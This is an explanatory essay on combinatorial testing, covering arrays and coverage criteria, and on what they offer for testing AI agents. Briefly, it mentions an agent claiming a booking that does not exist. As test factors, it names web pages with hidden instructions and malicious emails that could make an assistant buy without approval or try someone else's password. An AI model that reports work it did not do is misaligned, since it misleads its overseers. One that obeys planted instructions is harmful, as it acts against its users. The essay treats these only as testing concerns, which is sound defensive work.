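# Combinatorial testing and path coverage as precedents for testing AI agents

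## Why neither software nor agents can be tested exhaustively

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Trying every possible input is infeasible for almost any real program. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) showed this for a single circuit, which multiplied two 27-bit integers in a machine at his university. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such integers, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that none are left. He also thought that anyone who wants more than a sample has to look inside the mechanism and use its structure.

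Engineers have since developed methods for choosing a small number of tests well. AI agents, in which a language model decides what to do next, raise the same problem, and it is unclear how much of the older work applies to them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs.

### What an agent is

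A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary program code, called the harness, gives it tools and carries out the calls it makes. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an evaluation of "an agent" is always an evaluation of the harness and the model working together.

In a typical run, the harness sends the model a task, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which contains the tool's name and arguments (for a mail tool, the recipient and the message). The harness checks the call against the permissions, runs it, and adds the result to the model's next input. Then the model makes another call or writes its final answer. The harness can be a large program. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness of OpenClaw,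 a popular open-source agent, has over 196,000 lines of code.

A trajectory is the full record of one run, with its actions, tool calls and results in order. Huo and colleagues also include the model's written reasoning. They argue that many failures are visible only in this record. For example, an agent can mail a contract to the wrong person and then write a good summary of it, and a tester who reads only the summary will pass the run.

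### Configurations multiply across factors, paths across steps

The number of possible tests grows for two reasons. One is that systems have settings. Testers call each thing they can set a factor, and each option for it a value. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of an application that has to run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. That makes 3 · 2 · 2 · 2 · 3 = 72 platforms. Each further factor multiplies the total by its number of values. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) describes an online shop with four factors of three values each, which has 81 configurations, and a system with 20 factors of five values each, which has about 95 trillion.

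The other reason is that programs do things in sequence. If a system has several options at each step, each additional step multiplies the number of paths, even when the settings stay fixed.

An invented office assistant, the running example throughout, shows both kinds of growth. It has four factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Site it works on | webmail, shop, code host |
| Permission mode | ask before every action, ask before risky ones, never ask |
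| Channel by which outside text enters | web page, email, file |
| Account | guest, member, administrator |

That gives 3⁴ = 81 configurations, as in the online shop. If a run takes one minute, a tester can try every combination of settings in under an hour and a half. With ten such factors, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 configurations, which would take 41 days to run.

The assistant has far more possible paths than configurations. It has five tools: search, open page, read mail, send mail and write file. That allows five possible first calls, 25 sequences of two calls, and 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences of ten. Testing every ten-call sequence at one minute each would take more than 18 years in one configuration and about 1,500 years in all 81. Huo and colleagues note that agents resolving issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps, and 40 calls with five tools allow about 9 × 10²⁷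 sequences.

These counts treat a message to a colleague and a message to a stranger as the same step, since both are calls to "send mail". They leave out every variation in the arguments and in the text the assistant reads. But they include many sequences that no sensible run would contain, such as ten file writes in a row. The harness does not rule these out, and nobody can say in advance exactly which ones the model will never produce.

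### Faults, failures and oracles

Kuhn and colleagues distinguish faults from failures, following the definitions of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. A fault is a difference between the program and a correct version of it. A failure is the wrong behaviour that results when the program runs. One fault can cause many failures or none, depending on the inputs and the execution path. In their example, a piece of bad code sits inside two nested conditions and runs only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. All other inputs give correct results. This is an interaction fault, which causes a failure only when two or more factors have particular values at once.

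The office assistant could also have a fault that causes a failure only when two settings combine. Suppose its harness keeps a list of risky tools, and the copy for administrator accounts lacks "send mail". The missing entry is the fault, and the failure is an email sent without anybody's approval. This failure can happen only when the permission mode is "ask before risky ones" and the account is "administrator". In the mode "ask before every action", the harness asks for approval anyway, and in the mode "never ask", no one expects it to. Nine of the 81 configurations meet both conditions, and even in those nine, the test passes if the model doesn't send any mail.

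The definition of a fault fits the harness better than it fits the model. If the model misreads a request and overwrites the wrong file, the failure is obvious, but there is no faulty line of code to compare with a correct one. It is also hard to trace the failure to a particular step. Huo and colleagues describe how an early reasoning error can compound through later steps and surface only at the end of a run.

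A test can detect a failure only if it has an oracle, a way to decide whether the behaviour was right. Kuhn and colleagues remark that generating 1,000 test inputs is of little help if nobody can determine what the system should produce for each. The easiest oracle is to watch for crashes, but it misses programs that run smoothly and give wrong answers. Bryce and colleagues observe that such a program could put an online bookseller out of business.

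Anthropic calls the logic that scores an agent's run a "grader"; the judge may be program code, another model or a person. A grader can examine the trajectory or the outcome, which is the state of the environment after the run. The distinction matters because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Graders can also reject good solutions. In one flight-booking benchmark task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that led to a better solution for the user, but the evaluation as written counted this as a failure.

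How hard the oracle problem is depends a good deal on what is being checked. For the missing list entry, it is enough to check that, in any mode that requires approval, an approval comes before each email in the trajectory. It is harder to check whether the email was well judged. Huo and colleagues stress that the same request can have several acceptable answers, so a check has to allow legitimate variation and still catch real failures.

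### Counting what the tests have exercised

A test suite cannot include every possible test, so testers measure it against a coverage criterion, which is a rule that lists what the suite must exercise. Each item on the list is an obligation, and coverage is the fraction of obligations that the suite has met.

The simplest list of things to cover when testing an agent is the list of its tools. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the fraction of these tools that a test suite triggers, so a suite that triggers three of an agent's ten tools has a coverage of 0.30. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, use a broader list for systems in which several agents hand work to one another. Their main example, an airline customer-service system with three agents and two tools, yields 13 obligations that the tests must meet. Each agent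 must take part in some test (three obligations), each must use the tools it is allowed to use (two), and each hand-off from one agent to another must occur (four). The remaining four concern tools that an agent must not use. For these, the record must show a refusal, a blocked attempt or some other sign that the test challenged the restriction, and the absence of a call is not enough.

High coverage does not prove correctness. In *AgentAssay*, one trivial call to a tool raises the coverage score as much as a hundred varied calls to it. If a test suite for the office assistant sends only a single email from a guest account, it covers "send mail" but cannot find the missing list entry.

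Engineers have three kinds of methods for deciding what to put on the list and how to cover it with few tests. Combinatorial testing covers every small combination of settings, such as every pair, with a compact table of tests called a covering array. Code coverage follows Dijkstra's advice to look inside the program, and measures how many of its branches or paths the tests have run. Model-based testing starts with a simplified model of the system, made up of states and the transitions between them, and derives tests that follow those transitions.

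### Where agents depart from ordinary software

In an ordinary program, the input largely determines the path. A tester who wants to exercise a particular branch looks for an input that reaches it, and if one exists, it will reach that branch again on later runs. With an agent, the tester can try to influence the path by changing the task, the environment or the starting state, but the model still determines the next tool call. For ten workflows, Kahani and Bagherzadeh generated plain-language requests, each meant to trigger a particular tool use or hand-off, with a limited budget for refining them. The requests triggered 54 of 75 tool uses and 36 of 48 hand-offs. The workflows' specifications also allowed the 21 tool uses and 12 hand-offs that were missed. Better requests or a larger budget might have triggered some of these.

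An agent also behaves differently on repeated runs of the same test. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models from 2024 and 2025 attempt each of 19 tasks ten times. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, consistency averaged 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences, depending on the model.

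That is a tiny fraction of the millions of theoretically possible sequences, which is encouraging for testers. But the tasks were short, with even the hard ones averaging about three calls, and newer models may vary more or less. Runs were also more often correct when a model kept closely to one sequence of tools across its ten runs (90.2%, against 61.2% when it did not). Differences in arguments showed no such link with correctness.

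*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between whether repeated runs reach the same outcome and whether they take similar paths to it. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that outcomes vary too, with 22.5% of model-task pairs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, succeeding in some runs and failing in others. Removing the randomness from how the model picks its words did not consistently make agents more reliable in the experiments of *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026).

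Open text is another obstacle to exhaustive testing, because combinatorial testing needs a short list of values for every factor. Even in older software, a single number can have billions of values, so Kuhn and colleagues advise testers to reduce such a range to a few representative values. This is straightforward for pressure and volume. The code compares pressure with 10, for example, so one value below 10 and one above will exercise both sides of the comparison. A sentence has no such threshold, or at least none that a tester can find in the code. The office assistant's channel factor has only three values, but one of them, "web page", covers every page anyone could write, including pages with instructions aimed at the assistant.

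Wording changes what agents do. When Yagubyan made requests deliberately vague, the agreement between arguments across runs fell to 0.52, from 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. The harness also has to interpret whatever text the model writes. Xiong and colleagues found that developers' tests generally cover the parts of a harness that handle a fixed set of options, such as checks on tool actions, better than the parts where the model's output could be almost anything.

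## How covering arrays test many combinations in few runs

A covering array is a table of tests in which every small combination of values appears in at least one row. Each row is a test and each column is a factor. CA(N; t, k, v) denotes an array with N rows and k factors that take v values each. The strength t is the size of the combinations the array covers, so any t columns contain all vᵗ combinations of their values at least once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses CAN(t, k, v) for the smallest N for which such an array exists. Pairwise testing means testing with strength-2 arrays.

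The method saves work because each run tests many combinations. A run of the office assistant fixes four factors, which form six pairs, so one run covers six value pairs. There are 54 value pairs in all, nine for each pair of factors, so nine runs would be enough if no value pair appeared twice.

### Nine runs for the office assistant

Simple arithmetic produces such a set of nine runs. Each factor's values get the numbers 0, 1 and 2, in the order the first section listed them. The site number a and the permission number b run through all nine pairs. For each pair, the channel number is the remainder when a + b is divided by 3, and the account number is the remainder when a + 2b is divided by 3. For a = 1 and b = 2, the sums are 3 and 5, so the channel is 0 (web page) and the account is 2 (administrator).

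| Row | Site (a) | Permission mode (b) | Channel (a + b) | Account (a + 2b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 webmail | 0 ask before every action | 0 web page | 0 guest |
| 2 | 0 webmail | 1 ask before risky ones | 1 email | 2 administrator |
| 3 | 0 webmail | 2 never ask | 2 file | 1 member |
| 4 | 1 shop | 0 ask before every action | 1 email | 1 member |
| 5 | 1 shop | 1 ask before risky ones | 2 file | 0 guest |
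| 6 | 1 shop | 2 never ask | 0 web page | 2 administrator |
| 7 | 2 code host | 0 ask before every action | 2 file | 2 administrator |
| 8 | 2 code host | 1 ask before risky ones | 0 web page | 1 member |
| 9 | 2 code host | 2 never ask | 1 email | 0 guest |

The values in any two columns are enough to work out a and b. For example, subtracting the channel from the account gives b, and subtracting b from the channel gives a. Two different rows therefore can't have the same values in both columns. Any two columns have nine possible value pairs, and there are nine rows, so each value pair appears exactly once.

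Row 2 is the only row that combines "ask before risky ones" with an administrator account, so only that run can reveal the missing "send mail" entry in the administrators' list of risky tools. The array supplies only the settings. The task and the oracle must come from elsewhere, and the task has to involve sending mail to reveal this fault. Kuhn and colleagues describe running the same test suite in every configuration of the array.

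The nine runs do much worse on triples, covering only a third of them. Four factors form four groups of three, each with 27 combinations of values, for a total of 108 triples. Each run contains four triples, so the nine runs cover 36. One missing triple combines a shop, the "never ask" mode and text that arrives by email. If a malicious email could get the assistant to buy something without approval, these nine runs would not show it. The next section looks at the empirical question of how often real failures need three or more values at once.

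The nine-row table is also an orthogonal array, which Petke (2017), in *Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, defines as an array where every combination of t values appears exactly λ times, with λ a fixed number (here 1). A covering array only has to contain each combination at least once. According to Petke, engineers at AT&T described designing tests with orthogonal arrays in 1992, and the first paper on the AETG tool used covering arrays instead two years later. A covering array needs fewer rows once the assistant gets a fifth factor with three values. Nine rows can hold at most four such factors without repeating a pair, and an orthogonal array of strength 2 must have a multiple of nine rows, so the next possible size is 18, compared with 11 for a covering array.

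### Why many factors are cheap and many values are dear

The number of rows grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ · log k. The vᵗ term arises because any t factors have vᵗ combinations of values and each row contains only one of them, so an array needs at least vᵗ rows.

The logarithm arises because each row covers one combination of values from every group of t factors. Suppose a tester fills in N rows at random. Any one row contains a given combination of t values with probability 1/vᵗ, so all N rows miss it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−N/vᵗ). There are C(k, t) · vᵗ combinations to cover, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the k factors. Once N exceeds vᵗ · ln(C(k, t) · vᵗ), the average number of missed combinations is below one, so at least one table of that size must cover them all. C(k, t) grows no faster than kᵗ, so its logarithm grows no faster than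 t · log k.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, describe a device with 20 inputs of ten values each. It has 10²⁰ possible combinations, yet one tool covered every pair of values from different inputs in 180 tests. No tool could have used fewer than 100, because any two inputs have 100 pairs of values. Covering every combination of values for any four inputs takes at least 10,000 tests, and they estimate that about 20,000 would be realistic.

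On/off factors need even fewer tests. The minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of settings is known exactly for these factors. Serra and colleagues show that ten factors need six tests, and by the same formula 1,000 factors need 14. The NIST guide by Kuhn and colleagues describes a panel with 34 switches and about 17 billion possible settings, where 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches.

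Higher strengths cost much more. Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, generated arrays for ten factors of five values, and the NIST guide did the same for nine settings of an Android phone with three to five values each:

| Strength | Ten factors of five values | Nine Android settings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 29 |
| 3 | 308 | 137 |
| 4 | 1,843 | 625 |
| 5 | 10,119 | 2,532 |
| 6 | 50,920 | 9,168 |
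| All combinations | 9,765,625 | 172,800 |

Lei and colleagues also varied the number of factors and the number of values separately at strength 4. With five values per factor, going from ten to fifteen factors increased the array from 1,843 rows to 2,497. Keeping ten factors but doubling the values per factor from five to ten increased it from 1,843 rows to 28,985, close to the 16-fold (2⁴) increase that the formula predicts. This is why NIST, the US standards institute behind the guide, advises keeping each factor below about ten values and not worrying about having hundreds of factors.

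This helps when testing agents, which have many settings with few options each. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues report in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* that fewer than 27 rows cover all pairs of values for up to 59 factors with three values each. If the office assistant had ten such factors, testing every combination would take 41 days at a minute per run, while covering all pairs would take less than half an hour.

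### Building an array row by row

The arithmetic behind the nine-row table works only for certain sizes. Real systems can have two values for one factor and seven for another, so testers use algorithms that accept any mixture. One family of algorithms builds the table one row at a time. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) introduced the best-known of these, and Microsoft's free tool PICT works similarly.

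For the office assistant, a simple version of the method begins with a list of all 54 value pairs. It starts a row with the value that occurs in the most pairs still on the list. Then it goes through the other factors in order, each time choosing the value that forms the most pairs still on the list with the values already in the row. When the row is full, it crosses the row's pairs off the list. It repeats these steps with new rows until the list is empty.

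Suppose the method breaks ties by taking the lowest number. The first row is then row 1 of the table above, and the second is row 4 (shop, ask before every action, email, member). The next three are rows 7, 2 and 3, and each of the five covers six new pairs. In the sixth row, after "shop" and "ask before risky ones", the channels "web page" and "file" tie, as each forms two uncovered pairs. The method takes "web page", after which every choice of account repeats at least one covered pair. The row covers only five new pairs, when it could have covered six with "file", so the finished table needs at least ten rows.

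A greedy method always takes the best next step without considering later ones, so it can reach dead ends of this kind. AETG reduces the problem by building many candidate rows with different random choices and keeping the best. Other programs start from a complete table and keep altering it in search of a smaller one. Lei and colleagues note that these searches can give smaller test sets but usually take longer.

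### Building an array factor by factor

IPOG, an algorithm by Lei and colleagues, starts with a table of all combinations of values for the first t factors, then adds the remaining factors one at a time. For each new factor, it first adds one value to each existing row (horizontal growth). If some combinations are still missing, it adds rows (vertical growth).

Suppose the tester of the office assistant wants to add the model version, "old" or "new", to the nine-row table as a fifth factor. This creates 24 new pairs, since each of the two versions has to appear in a row with each of the twelve existing values.

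Row 1 gets "old" by the tie rule. In row 2, "old" would add only three pairs, because row 1 already pairs it with webmail, and "new" would add four, so the row gets "new". The same procedure fills the remaining rows, where the versions happen to alternate, ending with "old" in row 9. Two pairs are still missing, "new" with the channel "file" and "new" with the guest account. Vertical growth adds a tenth row with "file" and "new" and leaves the other entries open. The second missing pair fits into the same row, so its account becomes guest. The tester can fill in any site and permission mode.

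Any other assignment of versions to the nine rows would also have required a tenth row. One version must take at least five of the nine rows, and any five rows include all three rows that contain some value, so the other version is never tested with that value. The added factor doubles the number of configurations from 81 to 162 but requires only one extra run.

Lei and colleagues compared their tool with four others on an aircraft collision-avoidance module with twelve factors. To cover all pairs of values, their tool produced 100 rows, the minimum possible because two of the factors have ten values each. At strength 6, it produced 10,919 rows, while one of the other tools produced 1,070,048, more than the 460,800 needed to test every configuration. The comparison comes from the tool's own developers and covers only one module, but it shows how much the choice of algorithm can matter at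 high strengths.

### Impossible combinations

Suppose that a guest has no mailbox, and so can't log in to webmail or receive email. This rules out 15 of the 81 configurations, including rows 1 and 9 of the nine-row table. The tester can't just delete these rows, because each also contains five legitimate pairs, such as webmail with "ask before every action", that appear in no other row.

Tools therefore let testers state constraints and build the array around them. For the office assistant, ten rows are enough to cover the 52 pairs that remain:

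| Row | Site | Permission mode | Channel | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | webmail | ask before every action | email | member |
| 2 | webmail | ask before risky ones | web page | administrator |
| 3 | webmail | never ask | file | member |
| 4 | shop | ask before every action | web page | member |
| 5 | shop | ask before every action | web page | guest |
| 6 | shop | ask before risky ones | file | guest |
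| 7 | shop | never ask | email | administrator |
| 8 | code host | ask before every action | file | administrator |
| 9 | code host | ask before risky ones | email | member |
| 10 | code host | never ask | web page | guest |

Nine rows would be too few. Webmail must appear with all three permission modes, so it needs at least three rows, and none of them can use the guest account. Either the member or the administrator must therefore appear with webmail at least twice. That account must also appear with the other two sites, so it needs at least four rows. The other of the two needs at least three rows to cover every site, and the guest needs at least three to cover every permission mode, which makes at least ten in total. Row 7 also happens to contain the triple of shop, "never ask" and email that the original nine runs missed.

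A constraint can also shrink an array. In the NIST guide's example of 72 platforms, ruling out Internet Explorer on Apple and Linux machines reduced the pairwise array from ten tests to nine.

Without constraints, a short formula gives the size of the smallest array for pairs of on/off factors. Serra and colleagues explain that the problem becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Most tools have relied on heuristics. Serra and colleagues propose what they describe as the first exact algorithm based on integer programming, a standard technique for optimising over whole numbers. They also propose a faster heuristic that often finds the smallest array.

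Constraints can also imply further constraints. If the tester adds a yes-or-no mailbox factor, forbids guests from having a mailbox and forbids email without one, then guests can't receive email, even though no written rule says so. A tool has to deduce this rule, or it will search for a valid test that combines guests with email, which cannot exist.

Testers need to distinguish impossible combinations from forbidden ones. A guest without a mailbox cannot read email, so there is nothing to test. But if a guest can reach the webmail login page, the assistant might try to log in with somebody else's saved password. A constraint that excluded this case would remove a useful security test.

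### When one fault hides another

A run can contain a pair of values without testing it. Suppose the harness crashes whenever it opens an email on the webmail site. Row 2 of the original nine-row table then stops before the assistant tries to send anything. The missing list entry stays hidden, because no other row combines "ask before risky ones" with an administrator. Testers call this masking. After fixing the crash, they have to repeat the row or put its untested pairs into other rows.

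Invalid inputs often cause masking. If a form receives both an age of −1 and a malformed email address, the program may reject the age and never check the address. The tutorial *What Is Pairwise Testing?* explains that PICT therefore allows at most one invalid value in each test. Czerwonka's *Pairwise Testing in Real World* counted at least 20 published tools for pairwise testing and found that most lacked the practical features industry needs.

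In agents, masking can happen without a fault. The model may stop to ask the user a question, decline the task, or finish without opening the email meant to bring in outside text. The row then counts as done, although the run never used that channel. A tester can use the trajectory to check for this, and count a pair as covered only if the run reached a point where both settings mattered.

### Different strengths for different factors

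With a mixed-strength array, a tester can cover the more important factors at a higher strength than the rest. For the office assistant, a tester might reasonably cover all 27 combinations of permission mode, channel and account, since together they determine who can get the assistant to do what without approval. This takes at least 27 rows. The same 27 rows can also include ten more factors of three values each and cover every pair among all 13 factors, using the same kind of arithmetic as the nine-row table. Covering every triple of the 13 factors would take more than 27 rows.

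### Measuring tests that already exist

Many teams already have a large collection of tests and don't want to start again. They can still count the combinations these tests contain. The count needs only the table of settings, so they don't have to run the system.

Coverage can be counted in two ways, which can give very different results. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues give an example of four tests for four on/off factors. "Simple" coverage is the share of factor pairs that appear with all four of their value combinations, which is two of six, or 33%. "Total" coverage is the share of all value pairs that appear in the tests, which is 19 of 24, or 79%. Kuhn and colleagues also prove that an array of strength t always covers at least 1/v of the value combinations of t + 1 factors, where v is the number of values per factor. This is why the nine runs covered a third of all triples.

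*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had written the tests without considering combinations, yet the tests included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables. A few extra tests can often cover the missing combinations.

A common way to test by hand is to start from a default configuration and change one setting at a time. For the office assistant, this also takes nine runs, the default and eight changes, but it covers only 30 of the 54 pairs, while the array covers them all. If the default is a member account in the mode "ask before every action", no run combines "ask before risky ones" with an administrator. However, covering fewer pairs doesn't always mean finding fewer faults. In an earlier study of five programs with 128 planted faults, cited by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza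 and colleagues, changing one setting at a time found as many faults as AETG's pairwise tests, with fewer tests.

In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of fault detection. Measures of how the tests are distributed generally took less computation, and the best measure depended on the properties of the suite. All eight projects were conventional software, so the result applies more directly to an agent's harness than to its model.

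### Choosing factors and values for an agent

Building a covering array requires a list of factors, values and constraints, which Qin and colleagues call the input parameter model. Drawing up this list is the hardest step when applying the method to an agent.

The model version, the set of tools, the permission mode, the type of site and the login state are easy to use as factors, because each has a short list of values and the tester can set it before the run. Cohen and colleagues also include user inputs and external events as factors, so a tester could add one for whether a tool times out or a pop-up covers the page. The tester must make sure the values stay fixed, since a login can expire halfway through a run and a provider can update a model without changing its name.

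For numbers, testers pick representative values by dividing the range into equivalence classes. This assumes, as Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo state, that if the system handles one value of a class correctly, it handles the rest correctly too. Because programmers often make mistakes at the boundaries of these classes, the NIST guide recommends testing the boundary and the values just beside it. In its example, a cash machine should allow withdrawals of up to $300, but the programmer has written "less than 300" instead of "at most 300". Only a withdrawal of exactly $300 reveals the error. If the office assistant has to ask before spending more than $50, the same method gives the test values $49.99, $50 and $50.01.

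Free text and page content don't fit directly into a covering array, which needs a fixed list of values for each parameter. A tester can sort web pages into classes, such as ordinary pages, pages with visible instructions to the assistant and pages with hidden ones. But no threshold in the code separates these classes, so nothing guarantees that the model treats two pages of the same class alike.

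A tester who reports 100% pairwise coverage has tested each pair of classes with one example. Suppose one in 20 pages with hidden instructions misleads the assistant. If this class of page appears in three rows of the array, with a different random page each time, the chance that the tests include a misleading page is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Using more pages per row raises this chance, but the coverage score stays at 100%.

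Describing text by several factors instead of one reduces the number of rows needed. A tester might describe instructions on a page by their position (top, middle or end), visibility (plain, small print or hidden) and tone (request, order or warning). Combined into a single factor, these features would have 27 values, and pairing each value with the three sites alone would take 81 rows. As three factors of three values, they fit with everything else into fewer than 27 rows, because adding factors increases the number of rows much less than adding values does. However, the array covers only pairs of these features and leaves out most of the 27 kinds of text. It also doesn't cover features that the tester didn't think of.

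Language models can help draft the list of factors and values. In early trials, they did this easily for common testing scenarios, and a second round of prompts helped bring out interactions and constraints. This makes it easier for inexperienced people to start. But a person who knows the system still has to check the draft, because a missing factor never lowers the coverage score. If a draft for the office assistant left out the account, nine runs would still cover every pair of values from the other three factors. If all nine used a member account, the omission would go unnoticed.

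NIST recommends a check that would catch this omission. After running a covering array, testers should measure what share of the program's branches it exercised. If the share is not close to 100%, they should revise the factors and values or raise the strength. In the example, the code that loads the administrators' list would never have run, which would point the tester to the missing factor. This check works for the harness because every decision the harness makes is visible in its code. But the check can miss a feature of the text that changes only what the model does, because every branch of the harness may run even if the list of factors omits that feature.

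## Do a few interacting factors explain most failures?

A pairwise array can miss a fault that needs three or more particular values at once. How far a tester can rely on pairs therefore depends on how many factors real failures involve, which only evidence from real systems can show. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the standard answer, the interaction rule, which states that one or two factors cause most failures, three or more cause progressively fewer, and all or nearly all failures involve at most six.

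Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo explain that if no fault in a system needs more than n particular values to trigger it, then testing every combination of n values is as good as testing everything. Nobody knows n for a new system, so they suggest looking at the record of similar ones. If a type of application has a long history in which no failure needed more than four conditions, a tester might aim to cover all combinations of five. In their example, a microwave oven fails only when the power is "high" and the time is 20 minutes, so the failure needs two conditions. The office assistant's missing list entry also needs two.

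### The failure reports behind the rule

The 2004 paper draws on several collections of failure reports, including Wallace and Kuhn's study of 15 years of medical device recalls from the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 109 included enough information to identify which conditions produced the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws in those 109. Only three flaws needed more than two conditions to trigger a failure, and the most complex needed four.

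Kuhn and Reilly (2002) studied error reports for early versions of two large open-source programs, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. When a report did not make clear whether a condition was necessary or just happened to be present, Kuhn and Reilly made conservative assumptions, so some of the highest counts may be too high.

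For the third collection, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a large distributed system that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was building to collect and store scientific data. One condition was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, two were enough for 93%, and three for 98%.

In the reports, failures in released products needed fewer conditions than failures in development projects, even though testing should already have removed the easy bugs from the released products. Some famous accidents also had simple triggers. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4, and a zero in one database field brought down the network of the warship USS Yorktown.

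Kuhn later listed six studies in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. In each, the most complex failure needed between four and six conditions. He called the evidence "certainly not conclusive". In one of the studies, on an aircraft collision-avoidance module, the researchers had planted the errors.

### Failures that never reach a report

The medical study had to leave out 233 recalls, or 68% of the total. If failures with complicated triggers were also the hardest to describe, they would be more common among these 233, and the figure of 97% would be too high. In the most extreme case, where all 233 needed more than two conditions, testing every pair of conditions would have detected only 31% of the flaws. That is very unlikely, but the data can't rule out a figure in between.

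The same problem affects any count that starts from failure reports, because a failure enters the data only after it occurs and somebody notices and explains it. Suppose every factor has three equally likely values. A failure that needs particular values of two factors occurs in one run out of nine, and a failure that needs particular values of six occurs in one out of 729. After a few hundred runs, users will have met most of the two-factor failures and few of the six-factor ones, so the reports will make failures look simpler than they are.

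*The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) compares simple bugs, which are often easy to reproduce, with bugs that also depend on some indirect factor and are generally much harder to reproduce. The analysis suggests that the bugs that are harder to reproduce involve more factors. A reporter is also least likely to explain these bugs fully.

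For ordinary use, the bias does limited harm, since failures that are rarely reported also rarely affect users. The bias matters more if a rare failure has severe consequences, or if someone can trigger it on purpose. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo ask for many more studies of other kinds of software before anyone generalises.

### Testing a spacecraft's planner with pairs

The Remote Agent Experiment on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe was the first time an AI agent controlled a NASA spacecraft. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe how they tested the agent's planner. The Remote Agent contained no language model. Its planner was a search program that took a list of goals and the spacecraft's current state and tried to build a conflict-free schedule of engine firings, turns and camera images. No human could step in between planning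 and execution.

The planner could fail by finding no plan within the time limit or by producing an incorrect one. The team wrote an automatic oracle for each case. The first only checked whether a plan existed. The second checked the plan against requirements written in formal logic. Spacecraft experts had reviewed English translations of these requirements.

The team described the planner's inputs with 20 factors, including the start time, the health of the camera, the thrust level and the duration of turns. The planner made some choices at random, so its random seed was also a factor. Each factor had between two and ten values. Where the real range was very large, an engineer picked a few values that seemed likely to matter. These values allow about 31 billion combinations, including impossible ones. The team covered every permitted pair of values with 126 tests.

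When one of these tests failed, the cause was often hard to find because the test differed from a normal mission in several values at once. The team therefore added 119 tests that each changed a single value in a setup known to produce a valid plan, so that any failure could be traced to that value. Most of the effort was manual. In a test cycle of 5.6 work-weeks, updating and debugging the tests and tools took three weeks, while running the tests and the automatic checks took 0.1.

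| Kind of bug | Found by changing one value | Added by the pairwise tests | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The two test sets together found 74 of the 84 known bugs in the first two rows, or 88%, but only 55 of the 109 interface and engine bugs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo mistakenly credit these results (over 80% and about half) to pairwise testing alone. A single unusual value was enough to trigger most of the bugs. Pairs contributed most where the planner ran out of time. Smith and colleagues suggest that such failures often come from several constraints interacting.

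A plausible reason for the weaker result on interfaces is that the factors described what the planner had to plan. A fault in how two programs exchange data may not depend on the values of those factors. The interaction rule covers only factors that the tester has included, so it doesn't apply to such a fault.

The pairwise tests also missed a bug that involved three durations: the time to start the engine, the time until the next navigation images, and the length of the turn towards the first asteroid. The team found it by chance while integrating the software. Testing all triples might have missed it too, because the durations are continuous and an equation relating them determines which values lie on the boundary. An array would have included a failing combination only if the engineer had happened to pick suitable values for all three.

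The tests also stayed close to the two missions that NASA expected to fly, so they could not find bugs that only other goals would trigger. Smith and colleagues worked out that describing goals more freely would take about 140 factors. If each factor had three values, 175 tests would cover every pair of values. That many tests would have been manageable, but the team would also have needed a program to generate the missions and filter out impossible ones.

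The planner showed no faults during the experiment in space, but Smith and colleagues did not treat this as proof that their method had worked. They wrote that they still had no objective measure of the planner's reliability.

### Would random tests do as well?

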